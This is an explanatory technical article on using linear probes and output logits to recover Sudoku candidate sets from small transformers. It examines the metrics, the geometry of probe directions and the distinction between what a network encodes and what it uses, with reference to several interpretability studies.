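# Probing transformers for candidate sets in constraint puzzles, and checking that the probe reads the model

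## What is a candidate set, and what is a probe?

In a Sudoku puzzle, the candidate set of an empty cell is the set of digits that could still go there. Human solvers pencil these digits into the corners of the cells, and most Sudoku programs store them in a table. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, has no such table. Researchers can train one to solve Sudoku from lists of moves alone, and it represents whatever information it builds up between the clues and its next move as long vectors of unlabeled numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a chosen property from those vectors. Probes have been very successful at recovering candidate sets from a Sudoku transformer. How much that reveals about the network depends on what counts as a candidate, what the training data contained, and how much the probe computed itself.

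### The puzzle and its two kinds of candidate set

A standard Sudoku grid has 81 cells in nine rows and nine columns, divided into nine 3×3 boxes. The puzzle supplies some digits, called clues. The solver must fill the other cells so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A properly made puzzle has only one solution. The rows, columns and boxes are called units. There are 27 units, and each cell belongs to three of them. Norvig (2006), in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, calls the other cells in those three units the cell's peers. Every cell has 20 peers: eight in its row, eight in its column, and the four cells in its box that are in neither.

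A cell cannot take a digit that one of its peers already holds. This gives the simpler of two definitions in use. The peer-based candidate set of an empty cell contains the digits that do not yet appear among its peers. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, write it, for the cell in row r and column c, as

cand(r,c) = {1, …, 9} \ (digits in row r ∪ digits in column c ∪ digits in the cell's box)

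where the backslash means "without". Take an empty cell in row 2, column 6. Its row holds 6 and 1, its column holds 5, 2, 3 and 4, and its box holds 7, 3, 5, 1 and 9. Between them these cover every digit except 8, so the candidate set is {8} and 8 must go there. Solvers call such a cell a naked single. The digits 1, 3 and 5 each turn up in two of the units, which makes no difference, since one occurrence excludes a digit as firmly as two.

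A hidden single is a digit that can go in only one cell of a unit. Suppose the cell in row 3, column 7 has the candidates 1, 3, 6 and 8, which aren't enough on their own to determine its digit. If no other empty cell in row 3 has 1 as a candidate, the 1 must go in this cell. These two rules are enough to solve many easy puzzles, but they leave 61 cells unsolved in the first hard puzzle that Norvig tries.

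Stronger strategies eliminate candidates without filling in any cells. In Norvig's example of a naked pair (he calls it "naked twins"), two cells in the top row each have only 2 and 6 as candidates. One must hold the 2 and the other the 6, so whichever way round they go, no other cell in the row can hold either digit. Suppose a third cell in that row has the peer-based candidates 2, 4 and 7. None of its 20 peers contains a 2, but the naked pair still rules out a 2 there. The remaining set, {4, 7}, is the solver-reduced candidate set.

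The two sets can differ widely. In the hard puzzle just mentioned, three neighbouring cells of the seventh row have the candidates {2, 8, 9}, {8, 9} and {2, 8, 9}. Those cells must contain 2, 8 and 9 between them, so the last cell of the row drops from five candidates (1, 2, 4, 8 and 9) to two (1 and 4). Norvig's program does not include this strategy, so it still lists all five.

A solver-reduced set therefore depends on which strategies the solver has. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, used a solver with seven strategies. Only two of these, the naked single and the hidden single, fill a cell. The other five only shrink candidate sets, and some combine cells from several units. In an XY-wing, for example, a pivot cell has the candidates X and Y, and two of its peers, the wings, have X and Z and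 Y and Z respectively. Whichever digit the pivot takes, one of the wings must take Z, so any other cell that is a peer of both wings loses Z. Shah and colleagues compared their model with solver-reduced sets, whereas Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes on peer-based sets. A good score on peer-based sets is weaker evidence of reasoning than the same score on solver-reduced sets, because finding a peer-based set only takes a lookup of the filled cells, while finding a solver-reduced set can take a chain of deductions.

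When all strategies fail, a solver can guess. It puts a digit in an open cell and continues, and if it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries another digit. This is called backtracking. Candidate sets help the solver choose where to guess. Norvig's program picks the cell with the fewest candidates, because a guess between two digits is wrong half the time, while a guess among seven is wrong six times in seven.

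### From puzzle to token sequence

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. Kniazev and Fijalkow give their network 729 placement tokens, one for each combination of row, column and digit, and a few special tokens. A training sequence, or trace, starts with one token for each clue, followed by an end marker. The moves of an ordinary solver program come next, such as 9 in row 3, column 5, then 4 in row 6, column 8. When neither naked nor hidden singles remain, a "push" token introduces a guess, for example 1 in row 8, column 8. If the guess leads to a contradiction, a "pop" token marks the branch as failed, and another push introduces the next attempt, such as 2 in the same cell. A success token ends the trace.

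The format follows *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025), with less bookkeeping. After the clues and a start token, the trace fills every cell that the two single rules can settle. If cells remain open, it adds a "rules end" token, the current guess level (how many guesses are active at once) and a guess, then resumes filling cells by rule. If a cell has no possible digit, the trace adds a "dead end" token, returns to the latest guess and tries a different digit in the same cell. Shah and colleagues earlier used a simpler format, with separate tokens for row, column and digit. It needed no guesses because they kept only puzzles that their seven strategies can solve.

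Training adjusts the network's weights over many such traces so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. The usual penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. Kniazev and Fijalkow count the loss only after the end-of-clues marker, so the network isn't trained to predict the clues.

Their solver also makes its choices in random order. If four naked singles are open and the solver is equally likely to fill any of them first, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of one quarter, for an average loss of log 4, about 1.39. A network that has found only one of the four does worse. When the solver has to guess, it picks at random among the cells with the smallest candidate sets and tries their digits in random order, so the best prediction spreads its probability over the candidates of those cells. The training thus favours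 a network that can work out candidates in at least some cells, but it doesn't require a complete list for the whole board.

The candidate sets appear nowhere in these traces. When a solver uses a naked pair to cross off a 2, it writes no token, and the elimination affects the trace only if it later allows some cell to be filled. Shah and colleagues note this about their own data, which lists only cells and their values. The training signal of Giannoulis and colleagues comes closer to revealing the sets, because they replace the usual loss with −Σ log pᵢ, summed over all valid next tokens. At a guess, those tokens can include the rival candidates for a cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow went back to the ordinary loss, with one correct token at a time. Their network is the cleaner case because no label in its training listed the possible values for a cell.

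### Inside the transformer

All three groups trained nearly the same small network, modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2. It has eight layers and represents each position in the sequence by a vector of 576 numbers. The initial vector depends on the token and its position. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this way of describing a transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The numbers a network produces while processing an input are its activations, whereas its weights stay fixed after training.

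A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For each position it takes a weighted mix of information from the positions up to that point, with weights that depend on what the vectors contain. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. In symbols, one layer does this:

x_new = x_old + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

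In these networks, only attention can carry information about a clue between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. The residual stream at the end-of-clues marker can therefore contain information from every clue but not from any moves, which come later. Kniazev and Fijalkow take most of their measurements there for that reason.

After the last layer, the network turns the final residual stream, a vector of 576 numbers, into a prediction. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The network takes the dot product of the residual stream with each of these vectors to get one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities: pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). Raising a token's logit by one multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

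The vocabulary has a token for placing an 8 in row 2, column 6, but none for "8 is still possible there", so researchers have to infer the candidate set. They can use the logits' ranking of the nine possible placements, which takes no extra training, or earlier activations, which requires training a probe.

### How a probe works and how to score it

Probes came into wide use in research on language. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers used them between 2016 and 2019 to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in the activations of language networks. The procedure carries over to Sudoku with little change.

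Let f be the property "8 is a candidate in row 2, column 6". The researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on several thousand puzzles and saves the residual stream x at one chosen layer and position. A few lines of ordinary code work out the true answer for each puzzle, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Logistic regression then looks for a vector w and a number b that make

P(f = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b)

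agree with those answers as well as possible. The product w·x multiplies each of the 576 activations by its own weight and adds up the results. The bias b shifts the total, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in a space of 576 dimensions, and the probe measures how far the activation reaches along it. Kniazev and Fijalkow fitted 729 candidate probes of this kind, one for each cell and digit, on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280 others. Fitting a probe changes nothing in the network.

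The simplest score is accuracy, the share of the probe's predictions that are correct. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other. If 8 is a candidate in a tenth of the test cases, a probe that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate. Exact match is stricter because it counts a cell's candidate set as correct only if all nine predictions, one per digit, are correct. If each prediction were correct 95% of the time and the errors were independent, exact match would be 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

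AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 means perfect ordering. Suppose a probe gives 0.1 and 0.2 to two digits that are not candidates, and 0.3 and 0.4 to two that are. Its AUC is 1.0, but with the usual cut-off at 0.5 it classifies all four as non-candidates and gets only two right. The direction w separates the cases, and a larger b would correct the errors. A high AUC with a poor exact match can therefore mean that the cut-off is badly placed but the activations still contain the information.

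### Decodable, computed, used

A candidate set is decodable from an activation if a probe can recover it from that activation. The network computed the set if the network itself combined the clues from row, column and box and worked out which candidates remain. It used the set if its output depends on it, so that altering the part of the activation that encodes the set would change the moves. Even a perfect probe score shows only that the sets are decodable, not that the network computed or used them. The clues already determine every candidate set, so a probe might derive the sets from an activation that merely preserves the clues. Even if the network did compute a set, later layers may not use the activations that encode it.

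Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A linear probe has limited flexibility, so for Sudoku we need to ask how much of the candidate rule a weighted sum can express. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that a probe can find a direction that predicts a property well but that the network does not use. The appropriate test of whether the network uses it is to intervene on the activation and watch the output.

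*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, uses a different set of grades. A property is weakly decodable if a probe works on fresh examples of the kind it was trained on, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone changes the inputs that determine the property. The third grade, steerability, concerns whether the model uses the signal to make decisions and corresponds closely to "used". Strong decodability is a useful check against accidental correlations, but in Sudoku it would not establish that the network computed anything. If someone adds an 8 to row 2, a probe that derives candidates from preserved clues will drop the 8 from the cell in column 6, and so will a probe that reads a finished candidate set.

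## Can candidate sets be read from a model's output scores?

Researchers can look for candidate sets using only the model's output logits. They name an empty cell, rank the nine digits by logit, and check whether the cell's candidates rank highest. Shah and colleagues ran the first direct test of this kind in 2024.

The network has 42 million parameters and learned from 1.8 million puzzles. Its accuracy depended heavily on the order of the cells in the training data. It solved 7.2% of new puzzles when the training solutions ran from the top left of the grid to the bottom right, and 87.18% when they followed the order in which the seven-strategy solver had filled the cells. Beam search, which here pursued five partial solutions at once, raised that to 94.21%. Most of the remaining errors came from picking a cell that was not yet easy to fill. When the solver picked the cells and the network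 supplied only the digits, 99.02% of the digits were right.

Because row, column and digit are separate tokens in this format, the test is possible. A researcher can append the row and column of any empty cell, and the network must then score the digits for that cell, even if it would have filled a different one next. Shah and colleagues did this for every empty cell on boards with 35, 40, 45 and so on up to 75 filled cells. Write f* for the cell's solver-reduced candidate set, k for the number of digits in it, and m for the k digits that the network scores highest. The cell's score is

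|f* ∩ m| / |f*|

or the share of the solver's candidates that appear in the network's top k. If the solver lists 1, 4 and 6 and the network's top three are 4, 6 and 9, the cell scores two thirds. The averages were:

| Filled cells | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|
| 35 | 93.19 |
| 40 | 93.23 |
| 45 | 94.14 |
| 50 | 94.81 |
| 55 | 94.70 |
| 60 | 96.60 |
| 65 | 97.71 |
| 70 | 98.54 |
| 75 | 99.37 |

Shah and colleagues sort the network's final logits and train no probe. They write in the results section that they are "not even training a linear function". But in the abstract, including the version on the conference's own site, they write that they decode the possible values from the network's internal representations "through linear probing".

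Reading candidates from the output scores has one advantage over using a trained probe. Sorting nine numbers cannot apply the rules of Sudoku, so the network itself must have done the work that put the candidates at the top, whereas a trained probe might do some of that work itself. But the method doesn't show where in the network the candidates arise, or whether the network has them before the sequence names a cell. The added row and column tokens give the network two more positions at which to compute, and it may work out the candidates for row 2, column 6 only once those tokens name that cell. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model implicitly keeps track of candidate sets, but their results fit equally well with a network that keeps no record of the whole board and works out each cell's candidates only when that cell is named. Distinguishing the two requires recovering many cells'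 candidates from a single activation, which trained candidate probes attempt.

### What the overlap score rewards

Search engineers call this measure R-precision. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* defines it as the share of the top R results that are relevant, where R is the total number of relevant documents. Because the list has R places, each wrong item in it leaves out one right item, so precision (how much of the list is right) equals recall (how much of what is right made the list). Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had already used this method in *Emergent World Representations* on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. They compared its N highest-scoring moves with the legal moves, where N was the number of legal moves.

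The measure works only if the researcher supplies the size of the true candidate set, which can range from one to nine for an empty Sudoku cell. Because the cutoff is always set to the correct number, the test doesn't show whether the network's scores can determine how many candidates to keep.

Even so, the 93% overlap is far above chance. For a cell with k candidates, picking k of the nine digits at random would include each true candidate with probability k/9, so the expected overlap is k/9. That is 11% for a cell with one candidate, 33% for three and 56% for five. Shah and colleagues estimate that many empty cells have two to five possible values, so guessing would average at most 56% on those cells.

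The rise in overlap towards the end of the puzzle is only weak evidence that the network gets better at cells with several candidates. Candidate sets shrink as the board fills, so more and more of the average comes from cells with a single candidate. For those cells k is 1, and the measure is ordinary accuracy on the top digit. The network trained on them and gets about 99% of them right when the solver points them out. The overlap could climb from 93.19% to 99.37% even if the network never improved at cells with three or four candidates. Separate averages for each k would show whether it did.

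Overlap is also a more lenient measure than exact match. If every set had three digits and every faulty set missed one, an overlap of 93.19% would mean that about one set in five was wrong. The averages cover only the puzzles that the network went on to solve correctly, so they leave out the boards where its candidates were most likely to be wrong.

### How far the row, column and box rules would get

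Chance is a very low bar for a network that solves most of its puzzles. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how much better a lenient measure can make a model look than it is. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each holding 1,000, until the grid is full. A model that gives every column a probability of one seventh, whatever the position, will still propose a valid move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

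The Sudoku counterpart is a network that has learned only the row, column and box rules. It ranks the peer-based candidates above the other digits but does not account for eliminations from techniques such as naked pairs or XY-wings. The solver only removes digits from the peer-based set. If that set has p digits and k remain after the solver's eliminations, the network's top k digits will be an arbitrary choice from the p, and its expected score is k/p. Where the solver has eliminated nothing, k equals p and the score is 100%.

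The answer therefore depends on how often the two sets differ, and Shah and colleagues say only that they can. If the solver had cut the set from three digits to two in a fifth of the empty cells and left the others unchanged, the network that uses only the rules would average 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 67%, or 93.3%. That is slightly more than the real network scored at 35 filled cells. The one-fifth figure is invented but not implausible, because the solver tries its easy strategies first and uses eliminations only when those fail, so on an easy puzzle it may never make one.

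The solver's candidate lists can also make a good network look worse than it is. If the solver hasn't yet needed a naked pair, its list still contains the digits that the pair would exclude. A network that had already found the pair might rank those digits low and lose points for it. A fairer test of reasoning would use only the cells where the two sets differ and check whether the network ranks the digits that the solver eliminated below the ones that it kept.

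### One cell, with and without the size

In the earlier naked-pair example, a cell has the peer-based candidates 2, 4 and 7 and the solver-reduced set {4, 7}. The logits below are invented for illustration, and the probabilities are their softmax over the nine digits.

| Digit | 4 | 7 | 2 | each of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented logit | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Probability | 43% | 29% | 26% | 0.3% |

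The solver's set has two digits, so the top-k method takes the top two, 4 and 7, and gives a perfect score. But this imaginary network has hardly ruled out 2, which gets almost the same probability as 7. The method leaves 2 out only because the researcher knew to stop at two digits. Raising the logit for 2 from 2.5 to 2.7 would put it ahead of 7 and cut the score to one half, though the network's output would barely change.

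Suppose we decide, before looking at any puzzle, that a digit counts as a candidate if its probability is at least 5%. The set then becomes {2, 4, 7}, which matches the correct peer-based set but not the correct solver-reduced set. The small change to the logit of 2 doesn't affect this result. Vafa and colleagues similarly choose a minimum probability ε, count every continuation above it as one the model accepts, and check how much their results depend on ε.

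*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) describes a Sudoku network that keeps a list of possible digits for every cell. It outputs a probability of keeping each digit and removes any digit that falls below a preset cut-off of 0.1. The network was explicitly trained on which digits to keep, so it isn't evidence that such lists arise by themselves. It does show that the same cut-off can mean different things in different networks, because its meaning depends on the training loss. Here the loss weights digits to keep eight times as heavily as digits to drop, which multiplies the odds that the ideal network would output by eight. An output of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a real probability of only about 1.4%.

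Thresholds also fail when a network has got further than the solver. If it has already computed that the answer is 4, it may give 4 a probability of 99%, which leaves the 7 below any sensible cut-off while the solver still lists it. The 7 might still rank second. It makes sense to report both results, since the threshold tests whether the scores show how many digits remain and the ranking tests whether they put the digits in the right order.

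### Why the candidates would rank high

Training to some extent favors ranking live candidates above dead ones, because lowering the probability of digits the network can exclude reduces its loss even when it can't yet find the answer. Suppose a network can apply the row, column and box rules but can't detect a naked pair, and three digits remain for a cell. Its loss is log 3, about 1.10, if it divides its probability evenly among those three digits, compared with log 9, about 2.20, if it spreads it evenly over all nine.

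The case is simpler for Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained one version on games made of random legal moves, so even a perfect network cannot predict which legal move comes next. Its best strategy is to give every legal move the same probability, so training on these games in effect teaches it the set of legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network giving each of K legal moves a probability of about 1/K and each illegal move a probability of about zero.

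The solver-ordered Sudoku data don't train a network to rank a cell's candidates above other digits. Each digit in the data fills a cell that the solver could settle at that point, so a perfect network would put all its probability on that digit and never need to rank the others. In the forced test, the network must predict digits for cells that the solver could not yet fill, which it never had to do in training. If the candidates still rank high there, that is probably a by-product of how the network finds answers for the cells it did train on.

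Kniazev and Fijalkow found a mechanism in their own Sudoku network that would have this effect. Each layer's attention has eight parallel heads, and many heads in the middle layers concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes. If a digit is already in a head's unit, the head lowers the logits for placing that digit anywhere in the unit. If the digit is absent, the head raises them. A digit that appears in none of a cell's three units is therefore not lowered by these heads and stays near the top, whether the cell has one such digit or four. When a cell had only one, that digit ranked first among the cell's nine placements in 98.77% of more than a million cases, measured before the network's last feed-forward block.

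The heads compare digits with filled cells, which yields peer-based sets. This mechanism would not eliminate a 2 because of a naked pair. The network with these heads was trained on data from a solver that used only the two single rules and guessing. The network of Shah and colleagues learned from a solver with more strategies, so it may well do more. But the mechanism makes it more plausible that simple rule-following produced most of the 93%.

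Shah and colleagues also trained networks on Zebra puzzles, in which verbal clues relate a row of people to their houses, drinks and so on. Their best network solved 92.04% of puzzles, and in the introduction they report trends in solving accuracy similar to those in Sudoku. They don't compare the network's rankings with a solver's candidates in either the Zebra section or the appendix, which lists the seven types of clue. The answer format would allow this comparison, since each answer names a person and an attribute before giving the value. Random guessing would be harder to beat than in Sudoku, however, because an attribute in the smallest puzzles has only three possible values. With two of them open, a random pick would match a candidate 67% of the time.

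### Searching within the top four digits

If a test assigns every empty cell the same number of digits, it cannot give away the size of the cell's true candidate set. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*. They used a Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that applies the same layers repeatedly to an internal state and scores the digits for all 81 cells at once. It normally runs for 16 steps, then fills each blank with the top-scoring digit without checking the blanks against one another. On 1,000 very hard puzzles collected by members of a Sudoku forum, one trained version solved 531. Its solutions to the other 469 all broke a row, column or box rule.

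Krishna and colleagues then gave the scores to a backtracking program. The program searched for a grid that obeyed the rules, using only the network's top k digits in each blank. They limited the search to 200,000 nodes (positions tried) per puzzle.

| Digits allowed per blank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved, of 1,000 | 531 | 533 | 537 | 754 | 1,000 |
| Search nodes, 95th percentile | 59 | 59 | 659 | 9,304 | 16,049 |

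With four digits per blank, the program solved 754 puzzles, 223 more than the network had solved with its own answers. At least part of that gain came from the search. With nine digits per blank, the network's shortlist excludes nothing, so any ordinary solver could do the same job. In that run, the search alone solved every puzzle. The shortlist of four shortened the longest searches, but it also made the program fail on 246 puzzles that it could have solved without the network.

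The figure of 754 does contain information about the network's scores. Each puzzle has one solution, so a search within shortlists of k digits can succeed only if the right digit is in the top k for every blank. Krishna and colleagues separately counted the puzzles that met this condition, and the count matched the number solved at every k. The search limit therefore never stopped the program from finding a solution that the shortlists contained. These puzzles have 55 to 60 blanks, so random shortlists of four would almost never contain the right digit for every blank. It is unclear why adding the fourth digit helps so much more than adding the second or third. Krishna and colleagues also chose k = 4 on the same 1,000 puzzles, so the jump needs checking on new ones.

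The result is narrower evidence about candidate sets than the overlap scores because it tracks only the correct digit for each blank. A blank passes even if that digit ranks fourth, behind three digits already in its row. The output scores may also come from an unfinished calculation. When Krishna and colleagues ran the same version of the network for 512 steps instead of 16, the share of puzzles it solved without search rose from 52.1% to 72.6%. Some of the correct digits that ranked second to fourth after 16 steps might have reached the top with more steps.

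## What did trained probes find inside a Sudoku transformer?

A network's output scores show its candidates for only one named cell at a time. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes on the residual stream at the end-of-clues marker, before the network's first move, to test whether a single activation encodes the candidates for the whole board.

After training for six passes through 2.7 million puzzles, their network completed 97.5% of 150,000 new Sudoku grids without a mistake and got 98.4% of individual cells right. The two figures are close because the errors cluster in a few puzzles. If the errors were spread randomly across cells, the network would complete fewer than half of the grids correctly.

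All the probe scores come from 1,280 puzzles held back from training. This is essential because a linear probe can fit almost any labels when it has more dimensions than training examples. For this reason, logistic regression in *Probing the Probes* (2025) classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts tested. The Sudoku probes had 5,120 training puzzles, about nine for each of the 576 dimensions. That made the training set harder to fit, but the probes still had to be judged on new puzzles.

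### Three sets of probes

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained three sets of linear probes after each of the eight layers.

| Probes | Property | Score in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| 81 cell-content probes | which digit is in the cell | about 80% correct |
| 729 candidate probes | whether a digit is a candidate in the cell, if the cell is empty | exact match 1.0 |
| 243 unit probes | whether a digit is already in the row, column or box | exact match 1.0 |

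The cell-content probes came first because earlier work on Othello-GPT had found the board encoded square by square. Their accuracy reaches 80% after layer 4 and stays there through layer 7. That is far better than guessing among nine digits, but oddly low given that every clue token specifies a cell and its digit. From layer 4 to layer 6, the candidate probes recover all nine answers for a cell without error, even though no single token contains that information.

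At layer 8, the candidate probes get worse but the unit probes do not. The network is about to output a move by then, so it may no longer need a full list of candidates in a form that a linear probe can recover.

Kniazev and Fijalkow define exact match for the unit probes in two ways. In their text, one digit's status must be right in all 27 units, while in a figure caption, every digit's status must be right within one unit. The two definitions agree at a perfect score but can differ when there are errors. If each prediction were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, exact match would be 76% under the first definition, which covers 27 predictions, and 91% under the second, which covers nine.

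### From units to candidates

The unit probes and the candidate probes are closely related. Take one digit and one empty cell, and let r, c and b each be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column or box, and 0 if it is not. The digit is a candidate exactly when

r + c + b = 0

that is, when it is absent from all three units. Kniazev and Fijalkow word this the wrong way round in their explanation, where they write that a digit absent from the row, column or box cannot be a candidate. Their formula for the candidate set has it right, and so do their probe results.

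The rule suits a linear probe because the score 0.5 − (r + c + b) is positive for a candidate and negative otherwise. If an activation encodes the 243 unit facts along separate directions, a weighted sum with the right threshold recovers every candidate set.

A linear rule can also recover unit facts from candidates. If a digit is missing from a row, the solution must put it in one of the row's empty cells, so it is a candidate there. If the digit is already in the row, it is a candidate nowhere in that row. The sum of the digit's nine candidate values along the row is therefore zero when the digit is present and at least one when it is absent. Because the rules work in both directions, either kind of probe could be perfect on a network that stored only the other kind of information. The scores in layers 4 to 6 therefore don't show which kind this network stores. To find out, Kniazev and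 Fijalkow examined the probes' directions.

### The geometry of the candidate directions

The cosine of the angle between two probes' weight vectors is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the network kept 729 unrelated candidate features, most of these cosines should be near zero.

Suppose instead that the network stores unit facts. The direction for "8 is a candidate in row 2, column 6" would then be

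−(direction for 8 in row 2 + direction for 8 in column 6 + direction for 8 in the cell's box)

with a minus sign because presence counts against candidacy. If the unit directions are equally long and at right angles to one another, the cosine between two candidate directions for the same digit is easy to work out. The dot product counts the units that the two cells share, and each vector has a squared length of 3, so the cosine is the number of shared units divided by three. That gives 0.33 for one shared unit and 0.67 for two. Two different cells can't share all three, because only one cell lies in both a given row and a given column.

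The measured averages are very close to this at layer 6. In the table, a band is three boxes side by side and a stack is three boxes one above another.

| What the two cells share | Sum of units predicts | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row and box | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| column and box | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| row only | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| column only | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
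| box only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| a band, but no unit | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| a stack, but no unit | 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| none of these | 0 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

The prediction can be tested without assuming that rows, columns and boxes contribute equally. If the row, column and box directions are at right angles but differ in length, the cosine between two cells that share only a row is the row's share of the total squared length. The same holds for columns and boxes, so the three cosines should add up to 1. At layer 6 they add up to 1.005. At layer 3 they add up to 1.26, mostly because cells in the same box have unusually similar directions, so the simple sum does not describe the probes there. At layer 8 they still add up to about 1, but even unrelated cells now have a cosine of 0.12. The directions seem to have gained a shared component at this layer, which is also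 where the candidate probes start making mistakes.

Unit facts are also the more compact code. A 576-dimensional vector has room for 243 directions at right angles, but not for the 729 that the alternative would need. This doesn't rule out the alternative, because networks can represent more features than they have dimensions if the features overlap a little. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found 4,516 street intersections encoded mostly within 244 dimensions in a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan.

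For that network, Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by which moves were legal from them. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. Closeness on the map mattered less. In both networks, directions are similar when the same rule applies to the things they represent.

### Probe weights and encoding directions

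These cosines compare the weights of probes, which don't necessarily point in the direction the network uses to encode the property. Suppose one activation equals the signal plus some noise, and a second equals the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when the property changes, only the first activation changes, so the activations move in the direction (1, 0). *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the activations' direction a pattern.

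A probe's filter and pattern can point in very different directions. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 probes on two language models to predict which activations would lead to a right answer if copied into another run. The median cosine between filter and pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. Retraining a probe on different questions noticeably changed its filter weights but hardly changed its pattern.

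The usual remedy is to subtract the average activation without the property from the average activation with it. But Sudoku candidates are correlated. If 8 is a candidate in one cell, that cell's row contains no 8, so 8 is more likely to be a candidate in the row's other empty cells too. The differences of means for those cells would therefore be similar even if the network gave each cell a separate feature. These correlations could also affect the probe weights to some extent. A cleaner comparison would use pairs of boards that differ in a single clue, to show which way the activation moves when, say, an 8 is added to row 2 but not to the cell's column or box.

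Kniazev and Fijalkow also compared the placement tokens' vectors in the unembedding matrix, which requires no probe because the matrix is part of the network's own weights. The cosine was about 0.2 between placements of the same digit in the same row, and 0.37 if the two cells also shared a box. Vectors for unrelated placements were nearly at right angles. Training therefore arranged the output weights by unit as well. This makes it less likely that the pattern in the candidate probes comes only from how the researchers fitted them, but it doesn't show whether the network or the probe adds up the unit facts.

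### Moving a probe to another layer

In a second kind of test, Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the trained unit probes, unchanged, to activations they were not trained on. Probes from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on one another's layers, but probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on every later layer. They conclude that the network's record of the units first appears at layer 4 and then remains stable.

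The stability is well supported, since the same weights and cut-off work in four successive layers. It also fits the design of the residual stream, where a result written at layer 4 stays available unless a later layer cancels it. The evidence that the information is absent before layer 4 is weaker. A probe from layer 2 could fail at layer 5 because the direction changed or only because the scores moved relative to the cut-off, and exact match does not distinguish the two. Probes trained and tested in the same layer provide better evidence, since they approach a perfect AUC only at layer 4. This suggests that the information is missing in earlier layers, or at least not yet available to a linear probe.

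A low cosine between two Sudoku probes wouldn't prove that they rely on different information. Testing one probe on the other's task can show a connection that the cosine doesn't show. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) probed models that answer questions about videos, to see whether the activations show that the evidence for an answer has already appeared. One probe was trained on color questions and another on size questions. The cosine between them was only 0.27, yet the color probe reached an AUC of 0.94 on size questions.

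### Moving a probe to a later move

Kniazev and Fijalkow also applied the unit probes from the end-of-clues marker to every later step of the solution. Exact match falls steadily towards zero as the board fills. AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, stays at about 1.0 throughout for layers 4 to 7 and falls only to about 0.98 for the probes from layer 8.

Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the collapse to the probes' fixed biases. A bias fitted to the sparse opening board doesn't suit later boards, because the base rate, meaning how often the answer is yes, changes greatly during a solution. Most of the puzzles have 23 to 26 clues, according to the dataset's description on OpenML (2022), a site for sharing machine-learning data. Each clue puts its digit into one row, one column and one box, which fills three of the 243 combinations of unit and digit, so 24 clues fill 72 of them, about 30%.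 After 30 correct moves the share is two thirds, and on a finished board it is 100%. Candidates become rare even faster than absent digits do, because a digit must be absent from all three of a cell's units to remain a candidate there.

But a change in the base rate can't be the whole explanation. When the base rate rises from 30% to two thirds, the correction for a logistic probe is to multiply the odds of "present" by about 4.7. A prediction of 5% should then become about 20%, which is still below the 50% cut-off. The unit probes made very confident predictions at the end of the clues, with a squared error close to zero, so this correction would have flipped few of them. More generally, a cut-off that separates two groups perfectly still does so when their relative sizes change, as long as the scores within each group stay the same.

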